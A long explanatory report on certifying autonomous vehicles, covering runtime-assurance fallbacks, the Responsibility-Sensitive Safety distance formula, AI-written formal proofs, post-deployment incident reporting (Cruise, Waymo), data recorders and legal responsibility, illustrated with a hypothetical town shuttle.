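*Summarising a Framework for the Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2021) suggests building the upper layers of an autonomous system as a program that explicitly represents its beliefs, goals and intentions. A verifier can then check why the system acts as well as what it does. A car that speeds because it has misread the limit needs a different correction from one that speeds to avoid a crash. The paper notes that no standard at the time assessed intentions in this way.

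The framework depends on the developer keeping the layers apart. A single neural network trained to turn camera images directly into steering and braking would have no separate rules to check.

One of the seven case studies covers unmanned aircraft. Researchers had verified a decision-making program against part of the "rules of the air" that human pilots must know. For situations outside the rules, another project ranked possible outcomes by how bad they were. For example, an aircraft about to crash should cross a forbidden boundary into an empty area rather than come down on a crowd.

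For self-driving cars, Fisher and colleagues suggest that a car should slow down if it perceives a high risk of collision or has little confidence in its perception. The shuttle's developer could prove that the shuttle slows whenever its reported confidence falls below a threshold, but that proof would not show that the confidence falls when low sun blinds the camera.

Their roadmap for regulators starts with the human driver or pilot the system replaces. Regulators would list what a licence tests and how to assess the same abilities in software. A written exam, for example, would show only that a program had memorised the rules. They would also list the abilities that nobody tests because every adult has them. No rule tells pilots to check that both wings are attached, but software needs one. Regulators would then identify when the system may break a rule and what the controls assume about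 a human user.

Regulators would also have to specify a minimum level of service, because an air traffic control system could prevent every collision by grounding all aircraft. These tasks are sensible, but most of the work remains. For example, the UN rules refer to a "competent and careful human driver" without defining the term.

### Switching to a simpler controller

Runtime assurance avoids having to verify the most complex software. The main controller operates the system while a monitor checks for danger, and a switch can transfer control to a simpler fallback controller. Engineers often call this a simplex architecture, and ASTM F3269 is the aviation standard for it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter aircraft from hitting the ground. Its fallback is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

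The fallback has a narrower job than the main controller, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats this difference as fundamental to the design. The shuttle's fallback only has to stop the vehicle, and could not carry passengers along the station road.

The developer needs two sets of states to decide when to switch, and *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines both. A state is admissible if it meets all the safety constraints, and recoverable if the fallback can keep the system safe from that state onward. If the shuttle approaches a stationary obstacle at 40 km/h and can brake at 5 m/s², it needs 12.3 metres to stop. When it is 10 metres from the obstacle, its state is admissible because it has not hit anything, but no longer recoverable.

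The switch has to act at 20.5 metres instead of 12.3 because half a second may pass between a measurement and the start of braking, and in the worst case the main controller accelerates at 2 metres per second squared during that time.

| What the developer has to show | Evidence for the shuttle |
|---|---|
| The fallback keeps the system safe from every recoverable state | A proof that braking stops the shuttle in time, and brake tests to support the assumed braking rate |
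| The switch acts before the system leaves the recoverable states | A proof that 20.5 metres is enough whatever the main controller does within its limits |
| The monitor measures the situation correctly | Sensor tests in all permitted weather |
| The main controller cannot block the switch | Separate power and computing, and tests with deliberate faults |
| Returning control is safe | A proof that the main controller takes over again only with a margin to spare |

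The monitor could enforce the limit of 20 km/h beside parked cars, so that the shuttle could stop in 7.3 metres even on the same worst-case assumptions. If the shuttle were doing 40 km/h when a child stepped out 10 metres ahead, it would already be too close to stop, even if the monitor intervened immediately. Checking the limit requires only a speedometer, a reliable position and a map of the parking bays, all of which are easier to verify than a pedestrian detector.

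Some systems, such as the humanoid robot with its uncertified balancing software, have no simple fallback.

Engineers disagree about how much they must verify in advance. The traditional view is that the monitor, the switch and the fallback all need thorough verification. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proved that checks during operation can replace advance proof of the fallback. For instance, before the shuttle follows a new command, its computer could check that a safe stop would still be possible afterwards. If not, it would carry out the last stop that passed the check. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks prevented collisions among simulated F-16 aircraft even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. The approach allows better fallbacks, but the checks must finish in time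 and still need an accurate model of how the vehicle moves.

*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the idea to perception by pairing a learned perception system with a safety layer that engineers can verify. The design tolerates the learned system's errors during operation instead of trying to eliminate them beforehand. On the shuttle, the safety layer might use a laser scanner that detects any solid object without identifying it. The layer would not need to recognise a child to stop for one, but it might also stop for a cardboard box.

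### A formula for keeping a safe distance

In traffic, the fallback's success also depends on what other people do. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) makes assumptions about their behaviour explicit. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at the driver-assistance company Mobileye to express the legal duty of care mathematically, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS formalises five common-sense rules. A driver should not hit the vehicle ahead, cut in recklessly or insist on the right of way, and should take care where visibility is poor. A driver who can avoid a crash without causing another must do so.

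For two vehicles in the same lane, the minimum safe gap is

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b₁) − v₂²/(2b₂)

Here v₁ is the rear vehicle's speed and v₂ is the front vehicle's speed. The rear vehicle takes ρ seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to a during that time, and then brakes at b₁ or harder. The front vehicle brakes no harder than b₂. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

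Suppose a shuttle follows a car and both travel at 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres per second. The shuttle takes 0.5 seconds to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared. It then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, while the car may brake at 8. The shuttle covers 5.56 + 0.25 metres before braking and 18.33 metres while braking, and the car covers 7.72 metres. The safe gap is therefore about 16.4 metres, or 1.5 seconds of driving at that speed.

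If the gap becomes too small, the shuttle has half a second to respond and must then brake until the gap is safe again. The proof that the shuttle never hits the car works step by step through time. The shuttle starts with a safe gap, and no collision can happen while the gap stays safe. If the gap becomes unsafe, the formula guarantees enough room for braking to prevent a collision. Once the gap is safe again, the same argument applies. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a computer-checked version of the proof for vehicles travelling one behind the other.

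RSS can therefore serve as the rule for switching. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a design in which the fallback brakes when the gap becomes too small and returns control once there is room to spare.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the rules to junctions, pedestrians and hidden road users. They prove that no collisions would occur if everyone followed the rules, and claim that a vehicle that follows them never causes one. That claim is partly a matter of definition, because they hold a road user responsible for a crash only if that user broke the rules. They also acknowledge that two vehicles can crash without either being clearly responsible. For example, a car might swerve around a stopped van at the last moment, leaving the car behind it no room to avoid the van.

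The standard IEEE 2846 (IEEE, 2022), since amended, is less specific than RSS. It lists, for a set of scenarios, the minimum assumptions a developer must consider about other road users' foreseeable behaviour, such as how hard the car ahead might brake. A companion document, IEEE 3321, explains how to choose and check values for these assumptions. According to the working group's page (IEEE, *WG*), IEEE 2846 excludes perception and prediction errors and does not guarantee overall safety.

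### Where the guarantee can fail

The proof assumes that the shuttle has correctly located the car. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) estimates that even if a perception system missed only 0.01% of hazards, the probability of an accident in 9,100 hours of driving would not be negligible. The town's fleet drives about thirteen times that many hours each year.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that independent sensing systems can check one another. If each of two systems makes a dangerous error once in about 32,000 hours, and the errors are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. A developer could test each system with roughly 100,000 hours of recordings. The arithmetic is right but depends on the kind of independence that Butler and Finelli considered impossible to establish for software at such low failure rates. Fog, for example,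 could impair a camera and a laser scanner at the same time.

Another reply is to include the uncertainty in the calculation. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes an extension of RSS that uses the perception system's confidence. If the system is 99% confident that the car is between 15 and 18 metres ahead, the shuttle should choose an action that is safe throughout that range. This works only if the stated confidence is accurate.

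*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) tested a method for correcting perception errors during operation in 45 simulated scenarios where a camera-based cruise control had become unsafe. The method kept the car safe in 73% of them and lengthened those journeys by only 2.8% on average. It failed in the remaining 27%, where its description of the perception errors did not fully match the errors that occurred.

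The choice of parameters matters even if perception is perfect. On wet cobbles where the shuttle can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, the safe gap grows from 16.4 to 22.5 metres. If the shuttle kept the shorter gap, it could hit the car at about 22 km/h. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) finds that such variation makes it hard to guarantee safety without making the vehicle too cautious to be useful. One answer is to divide the ODD into smaller sets of conditions, such as dry and wet cobbles, each with its own parameters. The shuttle then has to recognise which set applies.

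Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the parameters because the parameters determine how much risk drivers may take. That would stop a manufacturer from choosing convenient values, but it would not make the values correct. If the car in front brakes harder than the regulator's value assumes, the shuttle behind it may still be unable to stop in time.

A vehicle can also follow the rules and still have a crash that a more careful driver would have avoided. RSS allows a vehicle to assume that people hidden behind parked cars will not emerge unreasonably fast. If regulators set that limit at walking pace, a running child would exceed it, and the shuttle could hit the child without breaking a rule. The duty to avoid crashes where possible helps only partly because it applies only once the situation is dangerous, when the shuttle may be too close to stop. Assuming a higher speed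 for hidden children would make the shuttle slow down earlier, but journeys would take longer.

*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) points out that RSS can assign responsibility in problematic ways when breaking its rules improves safety. Suppose a lorry is too close behind the shuttle, and the shuttle brakes less than RSS requires so that the lorry does not hit it. The shuttle has broken a rule even if everyone is safer as a result. Causal models of responsibility, which compare what would have happened under different actions, are meant to handle such cases.

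Whether a crash counts as avoidable depends partly on the chosen driver model. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) compared three such models on simulated collisions. Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), 97.1% of the collisions were preventable, compared with 79.7% under another model. The models gave conflicting results for 24% of the collisions. An assessor should therefore ask for results under more than one model.

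### Proofs written by AI

Cost has limited proof to the most critical functions, but AI is removing that barrier. In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that the model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) explains that Claude turned existing tests into proofs and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

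Claude's no-crash proofs show that programs exit normally without a crash or memory error. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points to the libraries, for inputs under 64 MB, on a model of one type of processor and operating system. Testing can try only a tiny fraction of those inputs.

A person could not review 180 million lines and does not need to. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that an AI system's mistakes while writing a proof do not matter, because a small, verified checking program rejects any invalid step. The method also works for very difficult mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days.

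The shuttle's developer could now afford to verify much more of the conventional software, including the monitor, the switch, the brake controller and the messages between them. It could also repeat the proofs for each update, every four weeks, which would preserve some of the confidence that the update would otherwise remove. Regulators could reasonably begin to expect such proofs where they once accepted testing because proof was too expensive.

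Making proofs easier to produce helps much less with the pedestrian detector. An AI system could prove that the detector's code never crashes and that the shuttle brakes whenever the detector reports a person. Both properties would still hold if the detector failed to report a child. Proving that the detector reports every person present would require a written specification, which a learned detector lacks.

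Developers can prove narrow properties of a network, for instance that no small change in brightness makes it miss the person in a particular image. Such a proof does not show that the network will detect a different person in different clothes, so it cannot replace representative data and statistical tests.

An assessor who receives thousands of AI-written proofs can let the checking program verify the individual steps and concentrate on what the proofs assume and establish. For example, the developer might supply a valid proof that the shuttle never exceeds 40 km/h beside parked cars, and the assessor would still have to judge whether that limit is safe.

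## Monitoring the system after approval

Suppose the shuttles have been running for three months when one brakes late on the station road and stops 30 centimetres short of a child. This near miss is evidence against the safety case's claim that the detector finds people early enough, but it helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it.

The developer first has to detect the event, for example by having the software flag every hard stop near a person. The shuttle must save the data before newer data overwrite them. The developer reports the event to the authority if it crosses a reporting threshold, and should investigate it either way. If its engineers find, for example, that the detector does not recognise children carrying cello cases, they retrain it, repeat the old tests and add the failure and the new evidence to the safety case. If the change affects something the authority approved,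 the developer also needs approval for the new software.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), which describes BMW's approach, gives an example of the first step. A dedicated team works around the clock to analyse every case in which a car in the fleet brings itself to a safe stop. A rise in such stops can point to a problem before anyone is hurt. Few authorities can yet check this kind of work. In-use assessment "remains conceptual, not yet operational", according to Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an article on a European research project trying to build a monitoring system.

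### Approving the correction

Under type approval, a manufacturer that changes an approved system must tell the authority, which decides whether the change needs new tests. UN Regulation No. 156 governs software updates, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that the regulation's newer version requires a software identification number for updates after a vehicle is registered. A manufacturer may also seek separate approvals for software in vehicles already on the road and software in new ones. This would help the shuttle's developer if next year's model had a better camera, because the town's fifty vehicles would need their own version of the detector.

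In the United States, no federal authority approves an update to a self-certified vehicle in advance. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days and provide a remedy, and the recall may consist of a software update sent to the cars remotely. NHTSA has more control over exempted vehicles because it can change their operating terms if safety problems arise, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026).

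Both good and bad corrections reach the road sooner under the American system. Under either system, the operating company can immediately limit the shuttles to 10 km/h on the station road or take them off it while the developer tests the new detector.

### What companies have to report

The draft UN Regulation No. 185 requires manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in service and report "critical and significant occurrences" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The thresholds are partly based on the triggers of event data recorders, the crash recorders in ordinary vehicles. In cars, one trigger is a change in speed of more than 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds.

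That trigger suits collisions between cars but not those with people. A 3,000 kg shuttle that hits a 25 kg child at 30 km/h slows by only about a quarter of a kilometre per hour on impact, so the rules need other triggers for pedestrians. Britain's list of drafting problems, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs in October 2026, includes inconsistent definitions of the safety systems that protect pedestrians and cyclists, and "logically inconsistent language" in the definition of a critical occurrence. Manufacturers could interpret such wording differently and report different events.

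In the United States, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes since 2021. It covers crashes in which the vehicle's driving automation was active at any time in the preceding 30 seconds. Since June 2025, companies have had five days from learning of a crash to report it if someone died or went to hospital, the vehicle struck a pedestrian or cyclist, or an airbag deployed. They have until the 15th of the following month to report less serious crashes that involve automated driving systems and cause more than $1,000 in property damage.

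Until NHTSA relaxed its crash-reporting order in 2025, companies had to file a first report of a serious crash within one day. The agency relaxed the order because some types of crash seldom led to further action. It also stopped requiring more than one company to report the same crash, and it dropped the monthly report for companies with no crashes to report. From June to the end of 2025, NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving Level 2 driver assistance. By July 2026, its follow-up under the amended order had contributed to seven investigations and seven recalls.

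Those recalls are good evidence that the order helps NHTSA find defects, but they don't make the reports a fair way to rank companies. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that a company with more vehicles has more opportunities to crash, and that companies differ in how much they can find out about a crash. A company with better sensors may report more crashes just because it detects more of them.

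The order's future is not fully settled. In May 2026, NHTSA sought approval to collect the reports for another three years (*Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget*). It is also drafting a rule that would add the reporting requirement to its regulations. Neither step would require a report of the near miss with the child, because there was no collision.

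Britain plans a broader system under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. An in-use regulator will be able to demand information from the company responsible for how a vehicle drives, order it to correct problems, fine it, and suspend or withdraw the vehicle's authorisation. *In use monitoring of AVs Safety Monitoring Framework*, an older proposal from the British transport research company TRL, recommended periodic reports so that the regulator could spot trends that no single event would reveal.

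The Act also provides for independent inspectors, who will investigate incidents to find out what happened and how to reduce the risk, without assigning blame. Air accident investigators have long worked this way. It makes sense to separate investigation from blame, because an engineer who expects to be blamed has a reason to say less. The Act's monitoring system is not yet in operation, so nobody knows how much data the regulator will get or how quickly it will respond.

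### Cruise leaves out the dragging

The robotaxi in Koopman and Widen's example belonged to Cruise. On 2 October 2023, it pulled over in San Francisco with a pedestrian underneath, dragging her about 6 metres. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the software had wrongly classified the collision with her as a side impact.

California had issued Cruise's permits without discovering that its cars might pull over with a person underneath. When one did, the car's video showed it almost immediately, and more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that investigated for Cruise, found that staff played the video over a poor connection and did not mention the dragging. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging.

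California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they respond after a collision. In 2024, it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete reporting, and later admitted in a criminal case that it had submitted a false report.

Detection and recording had worked, and the technical fix took about five weeks, but the company's report had failed. An authority could guard against this by requiring the unedited recording with the first report of any serious injury, instead of relying on the company's description. Britain's Act instead makes it a crime for companies to give false safety information or to withhold safety information in some circumstances.

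### Waymo passes stopped school buses

In September 2025, someone in Atlanta filmed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car had initially stopped. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. In Austin, the school district found 19 violations by Waymo cars that school year in footage from cameras on its buses.

No federal standard includes a test of whether a car stops for a school bus, so the main safeguard was Waymo's own testing, which had missed its cars' failure to do so. Because nobody was hurt, the crash-reporting order produced no reports. The evidence came from a bystander and from cameras that the school district had installed to catch human drivers.

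Waymo updated its software in November and filed a recall covering about 3,000 vehicles in December. The school district reported more violations after the update, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of NHTSA, opened its own inquiry. An update alone should therefore not close an investigation. The developer and the authority need to agree beforehand what evidence would show that the correction worked. For the school buses, this could be a set number of recorded encounters without a violation, including some at junctions like the one in Atlanta.

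### A blackout stops the robotaxis

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service that evening.

According to Waymo, its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker for confirmation. On the day of a widespread power cut, they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, and so many asked for help at once that some waited too long for an answer. Waymo responded with an update that tells the cars when a power cut is widespread, so that they can proceed more decisively.

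Waymo's cars could handle a junction where the traffic lights were out, but neither the earlier approvals nor the company's preparations had covered hundreds of requests arriving at once. The problem became visible when cars stopped and traffic built up behind them, and again there was no crash to report.

The town's control room could fail in the same way. Suppose each shuttle normally asks for help once an hour, and each answer takes 30 seconds. Fifty shuttles then generate an average of 25 minutes of work an hour, which two operators can easily manage and which would look acceptable in the safety case. But if a power cut makes all fifty ask at once, the last one waits more than 12 minutes.

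### The European proposals for fleet failures

GlobalAutoRegs summarises changes that the European Commission proposed in October 2026 for the second phase of the UN rules. One would require an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. Ordering all fifty shuttles to stop where they are could block an ambulance, so their plan might specify how vehicles clear junctions before stopping and provide for a few on-call drivers to move those that cannot. It might also name the person who can suspend the service.

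Britain has suggested a related requirement for how a vehicle performs when expected remote support does not arrive. This addresses the cause of the San Francisco problem more directly, since a vehicle that can safely leave a junction without a remote response is less likely to need recovery. The second phase should include both requirements, because no manufacturer will foresee every reason a vehicle might lose contact with the control room.

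The Commission also wants objective, measurable criteria for classifying occurrences, with speed-change thresholds for every vehicle category the rules cover. It would explicitly link findings from service to corrective action and a review of the approval. It would also split duties between manufacturers and operators so that, for instance, the shuttle's developer would not be responsible for control-room staffing.

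Another proposal is to use leading indicators, which measure risky behaviour before anyone crashes. The Commission cites research that used data on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from an American study of human drivers. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This means the measure would rank a random crash as riskier than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time.

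That is a good score, but crashes are so rare that most alarms would be false. Suppose a threshold catches 80% of crashes and flags 20% of normal trips. If one trip in 10,000 ends in a crash, engineers would have to review about 2,500 flagged trips for each crash caught. Such an indicator is better for spotting a change across the fleet, such as a doubling in close approaches after an update, than for judging a single trip.

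The working group meets in The Hague from 7 December to begin the second phase. All of these proposals are still open to change.

### What a recorder must store

After a crash, investigators want to know whether it would have happened if a particular part had worked. Suppose a child steps out 10 metres ahead of a shuttle travelling at 20 km/h. The shuttle brakes 1.5 seconds after the child comes into view and hits the child at about 14 km/h. A working detector would have started the braking after half a second and stopped the shuttle in 6 metres. If the monitor had its own laser scanner and was meant to start braking after one second, it too could have prevented the crash, by stopping the shuttle in 8.7 metres.

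If the child had stepped out only 5 metres ahead, a working detector would have reduced the impact speed to about 11 km/h but not prevented the crash. Investigators therefore need to know where the child was at each moment, to within about a metre, and they need data from inside the software.

| Recorded data | What investigators can learn |
|---|---|
| Speed, brake commands and actual braking | Whether the brakes did what the computer ordered |
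| Camera images and laser-scanner data | Where the child was and when the child came into view |
| The detector's list of objects | Whether it missed the child, or other software ignored a correct detection |
| The monitor's inputs and decisions | Whether it had enough information to brake |
| Messages to and from the control room | Whether an operator could have acted in time |
| Software versions and a common clock | Which software to replay, and the order of events |

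Ordinary event data recorders fall far short of this. European rules exclude location, date and time from the recorded data, so investigators could not use the recorder alone to match the shuttle's braking to a message in the control room's log. The rules also do not require recording anything the vehicle has no working sensor to measure.

The UN rules go further by requiring a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* calls for time-stamped records of events such as activation, leaving the operational design domain and falling back to a safe state. Around a collision, the system should also record the vehicle's motion and sensor information. In April 2026, the expert group agreed to make images mandatory from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The data must be retrievable through an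 interface that follows a public standard, so investigators do not need the manufacturer's software to read them.

These requirements cover the first two rows of the table fairly well, but their coverage of the other rows is less certain. An approval authority should not assume that "sensor information" includes the detector's list of objects or the reasons the monitor did not raise an alert, because every developer's software produces these differently. Britain's list of problems also includes the rules' omission of a record of remote termination.

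Seven seconds of recording before the trigger is enough to show a child stepping out, but it may not explain the event if an operator gave the shuttle a wrong instruction a minute earlier. California requires at least 30 seconds of sensor data before a collision, which is better but would still miss that instruction. A simple solution is to keep the small text log of decisions and messages for the whole trip and save the much larger images only around an event.

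There is disagreement about which events should trigger data recording in heavy vehicles, which matters if the shuttle is classed as a bus. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), the carmakers' and suppliers' associations argue that sudden braking is an unreliable sign of a crash and happens too often for detailed data to be stored for months. They are right about crashes, but a recorder that ignores sudden braking would lose the near miss with the child. The developer should therefore at least copy sudden-braking recordings to its own servers for review.

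Some newer designs would leave gaps in any recording. An end-to-end system uses a single AI model for everything from camera images to steering and braking, so it may have no separate detector whose output the vehicle can store. Japan warned in October 2026 that such systems make it difficult to reproduce events and find root causes. Investigators could still replay the images with the child made more visible and see whether the model brakes. The result would be useful evidence, but it would not identify a faulty part.

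### The public road as a laboratory

This monitoring is necessary because approval leaves important questions unanswered. *A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) argues that the European Union has built its regulation around these gaps. Since nobody can fully inspect how an automated driving system will behave in an open environment, Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 limits where it may drive and requires tests of the whole vehicle's behaviour instead of the workings of each component. It also relies on road tests and surveillance after sale, which removes the boundary between testing a vehicle and putting it into service.

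Eriksson considers the result a real-world experiment on the public, because the approval process never resolves the uncertainty and regulators keep adjusting both the rules and the technology after the vehicles reach the market. The criticism applies especially to pedestrians, because a child who lives on the station road cannot opt out of encountering a shuttle the way a passenger can refuse to board one.

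Monitoring systems in service helps regulators because it can reveal situations that the writers of a fixed pass/fail test did not think of. NHTSA similarly supports adjustable exemptions, arguing that fixed terms cannot keep up with systems whose abilities and operating areas change. The town also cannot wait for complete evidence, which would take its fleet at least 16 years to collect.

This is a convincing case for allowing some learning on public roads, but it doesn't answer the objection about consent. Medical trials have a similar problem, because doctors cannot know everything about a drug before people take it. Researchers usually need participants' consent and an ethics committee's approval, and many trials have an independent board that can recommend stopping early. A town cannot ask every pedestrian for consent, but it can hold a public vote on the route, publish the monitoring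 data and decide before the service begins what would suspend it. For example, two stops within a metre of a pedestrian in one month could suspend service on that street until someone independent of the developer and the operating company had reviewed the recordings.

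## Deciding who answers for what

Suspending the service would prevent further injuries, but after a crash a family also wants to know who was at fault and who will pay. People use "responsible" for both, and for other things. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates four senses of the word, adapted from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

### Four senses of responsibility

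Suppose the shuttle crash from the previous section happens on the station road on a January morning. Low sun blinds the camera, and the detector finds the child too late. The monitor's laser scanner does not help, because its window is dirty after the operating company skipped a week of cleaning. The shuttle brakes too late and hits the child at about 14 km/h, breaking the child's leg.

| Sense | Meaning | In this crash |
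|---|---|---|
| Role | Having a task or duty | The developer had to test the detector in all permitted light, and the operating company had to clean the scanner |
| Causal | Being a cause of the outcome | The detector's failure, the skipped cleaning and the child's step into the road |
| Legal | Being liable to punishment or to pay compensation | Probably the developer, the operating company or both, depending on national law |
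| Moral | Having to justify one's conduct, and perhaps deserving blame | A manager who knew about the dirty scanners and sent the shuttles out anyway |

Role responsibility concerns what someone is expected to do, while the other kinds are judged after an outcome. A cause is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the outcome. A working detector or a clean scanner would have stopped the shuttle in time, so the detector's failure and the dirty scanner were both causes. The remote operator's inaction was not a cause, because no command could have reached the shuttle in time.

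The child's step was also a cause, but nobody would blame a six-year-old for it. NHS England advises patient safety investigators to avoid the word "cause" because readers associate it with blame. Porter and colleagues think this worry is overstated, because causing harm is necessary for blame but not sufficient. Without the word, investigators would also find it hard to explain what went wrong.

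Legal liability has further conditions. In English or American law, the operating company is liable for negligence only if it owed the child a duty of care and breached it, and the breach caused harm of the kind the duty exists to prevent. If a technician carelessly skipped the cleaning, the employer would usually have to pay damages. Most serious crimes also require a guilty state of mind, such as recklessness.

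Liability depends as much on what a claimant can prove as on what happened. Porter and colleagues consider a fatal collision between a crewless ship and a crewed one, in which salt on the cameras contributed to the crewless ship's failure to recognise the other vessel. They expect a claimant to be tempted to sue over the cameras, because tracing an AI system's error back to a person is much harder. The child's family might likewise sue over the dirty scanner rather than the detector, even though the detector's failure mattered just as much.

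A person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they caused it, could practically have chosen otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. They deserve blame only if they also fell short of a moral duty or standard of care. A technician whose manager had cancelled the cleaning shift may have had no real choice. The developer's engineers might say they never thought of winter sun, but that is a weak excuse if any local bus driver could have warned them. The shuttle only has tasks and cannot choose to act differently, so Porter and colleagues hold that it can be neither blamed nor held liable.

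### Duties assigned in advance

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires every authorised vehicle to have an authorised self-driving entity, which has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test. The entity must have a good reputation and sound finances. For the shuttles, it would probably be the developer. A licensed operator must oversee journeys that don't require anyone in the vehicle to take over, and has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. The town's operating company would need this licence.

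This division leaves some doubt about who is responsible for the dirty scanner. An operator has to handle maintenance, but a shuttle with a blind monitor may also no longer pass the self-driving test. The two companies would therefore need to agree on who cleans the scanner, how often, and who takes a shuttle out of service if nobody has cleaned it.

Some vehicles will drive themselves for only part of a journey. While the self-driving feature is on, the person in a position to take control is the "user-in-charge". Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, this person commits no offence if the vehicle speeds or runs a red light. The immunity does not cover being drunk, driving without a licence, failing to pay tolls, or leaving the vehicle illegally parked. The person also loses the immunity if they deliberately tamper with the vehicle to use the feature where it is not authorised.

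Immunity from prosecution does not stop an injured person from getting compensation. In Britain, the vehicle's insurer pays first and may then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The law firm CMS expects the 2024 Act to be fully implemented in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*), so no real crash has yet tested how the Act divides duties.

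Germany assigns one of the duties to an individual. The Road Traffic Act, published by the justice ministry (Bundesministerium der Justiz), defines the technical supervisor as a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres. The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German and European Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024) explains that this person does not replace the driver and need not watch the vehicle constantly. The vehicle must alert the supervisor when it needs a decision. The owner has the supervisor's tasks in principle but may delegate them.

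Naming an individual makes clear whom the vehicle should alert, but the employer decides how many vehicles that person supervises and what appears on the screen. A supervisor who never received an alert should not answer for failing to act on it. According to the Library of Congress (2021), the vehicle's registered keeper must buy additional liability insurance for the supervisor. The keeper also remains liable for injuries even when not at fault. The German parliament's research service, in *Autonomes Fahren – Rechtslage und Markteinführung in Deutschland* (2026), considers victims fully protected as a result. It finds that the bigger problem is how insurers and manufacturers should divide the cost afterwards.

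German rules also require a full inspection every 90 days. *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), from the digital industry association Bitkom, calls the fixed interval disproportionate because autonomous vehicles continuously diagnose themselves. Self-diagnosis would be a good reason to inspect less often if the shuttle could reliably recognise a dirty scanner, but a scanner blocked by dirt may register an empty road.

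Factories and airlines divide the work in a similar way.

| Setting | Responsible for the design | Responsible for its use | Person nearest the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless shuttle in Britain | Self-driving entity | Licensed operator | Remote assistant |
| Driverless shuttle in Germany | Manufacturer | Keeper | Technical supervisor |
| Factory robot | Manufacturer | Integrator, then the employer | Worker |
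| Airliner | Holder of the design approval | Airline | Pilot in command |

In a factory, the employer takes over from the integrator and must maintain the robot and train the workers. In aviation, the company that holds the design approval must collect reports of failures and correct unsafe designs, while the airline maintains its aircraft and trains its crews. If the runway display described earlier sometimes marked a taxiway in rain, the approval holder would have to find out why. The airline would have to install the correction and, until then, tell pilots not to rely on the display in rain. The pilot has final authority over the flight but needs that warning to use this authority well.

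### When a duty to intervene is fair

Porter and colleagues propose four tests for a duty. It should be clear, suit the situation, be achievable with the person's abilities and support, and not conflict with the person's other duties. They consider it unrealistic to expect a human to take over a vehicle instantly.

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires the vehicle to give at least 10 seconds' notice before the driver has to take over. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) calls this a de facto international benchmark, but notes that the draft UN regulation on automated driving sets no minimum and leaves the manufacturer to justify its choice. Under the British plans, the user-in-charge must stay awake and in the driving seat but need not watch the road. They may watch a film on the built-in screen, which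 switches off when the vehicle issues a takeover request, but handheld phones remain banned.

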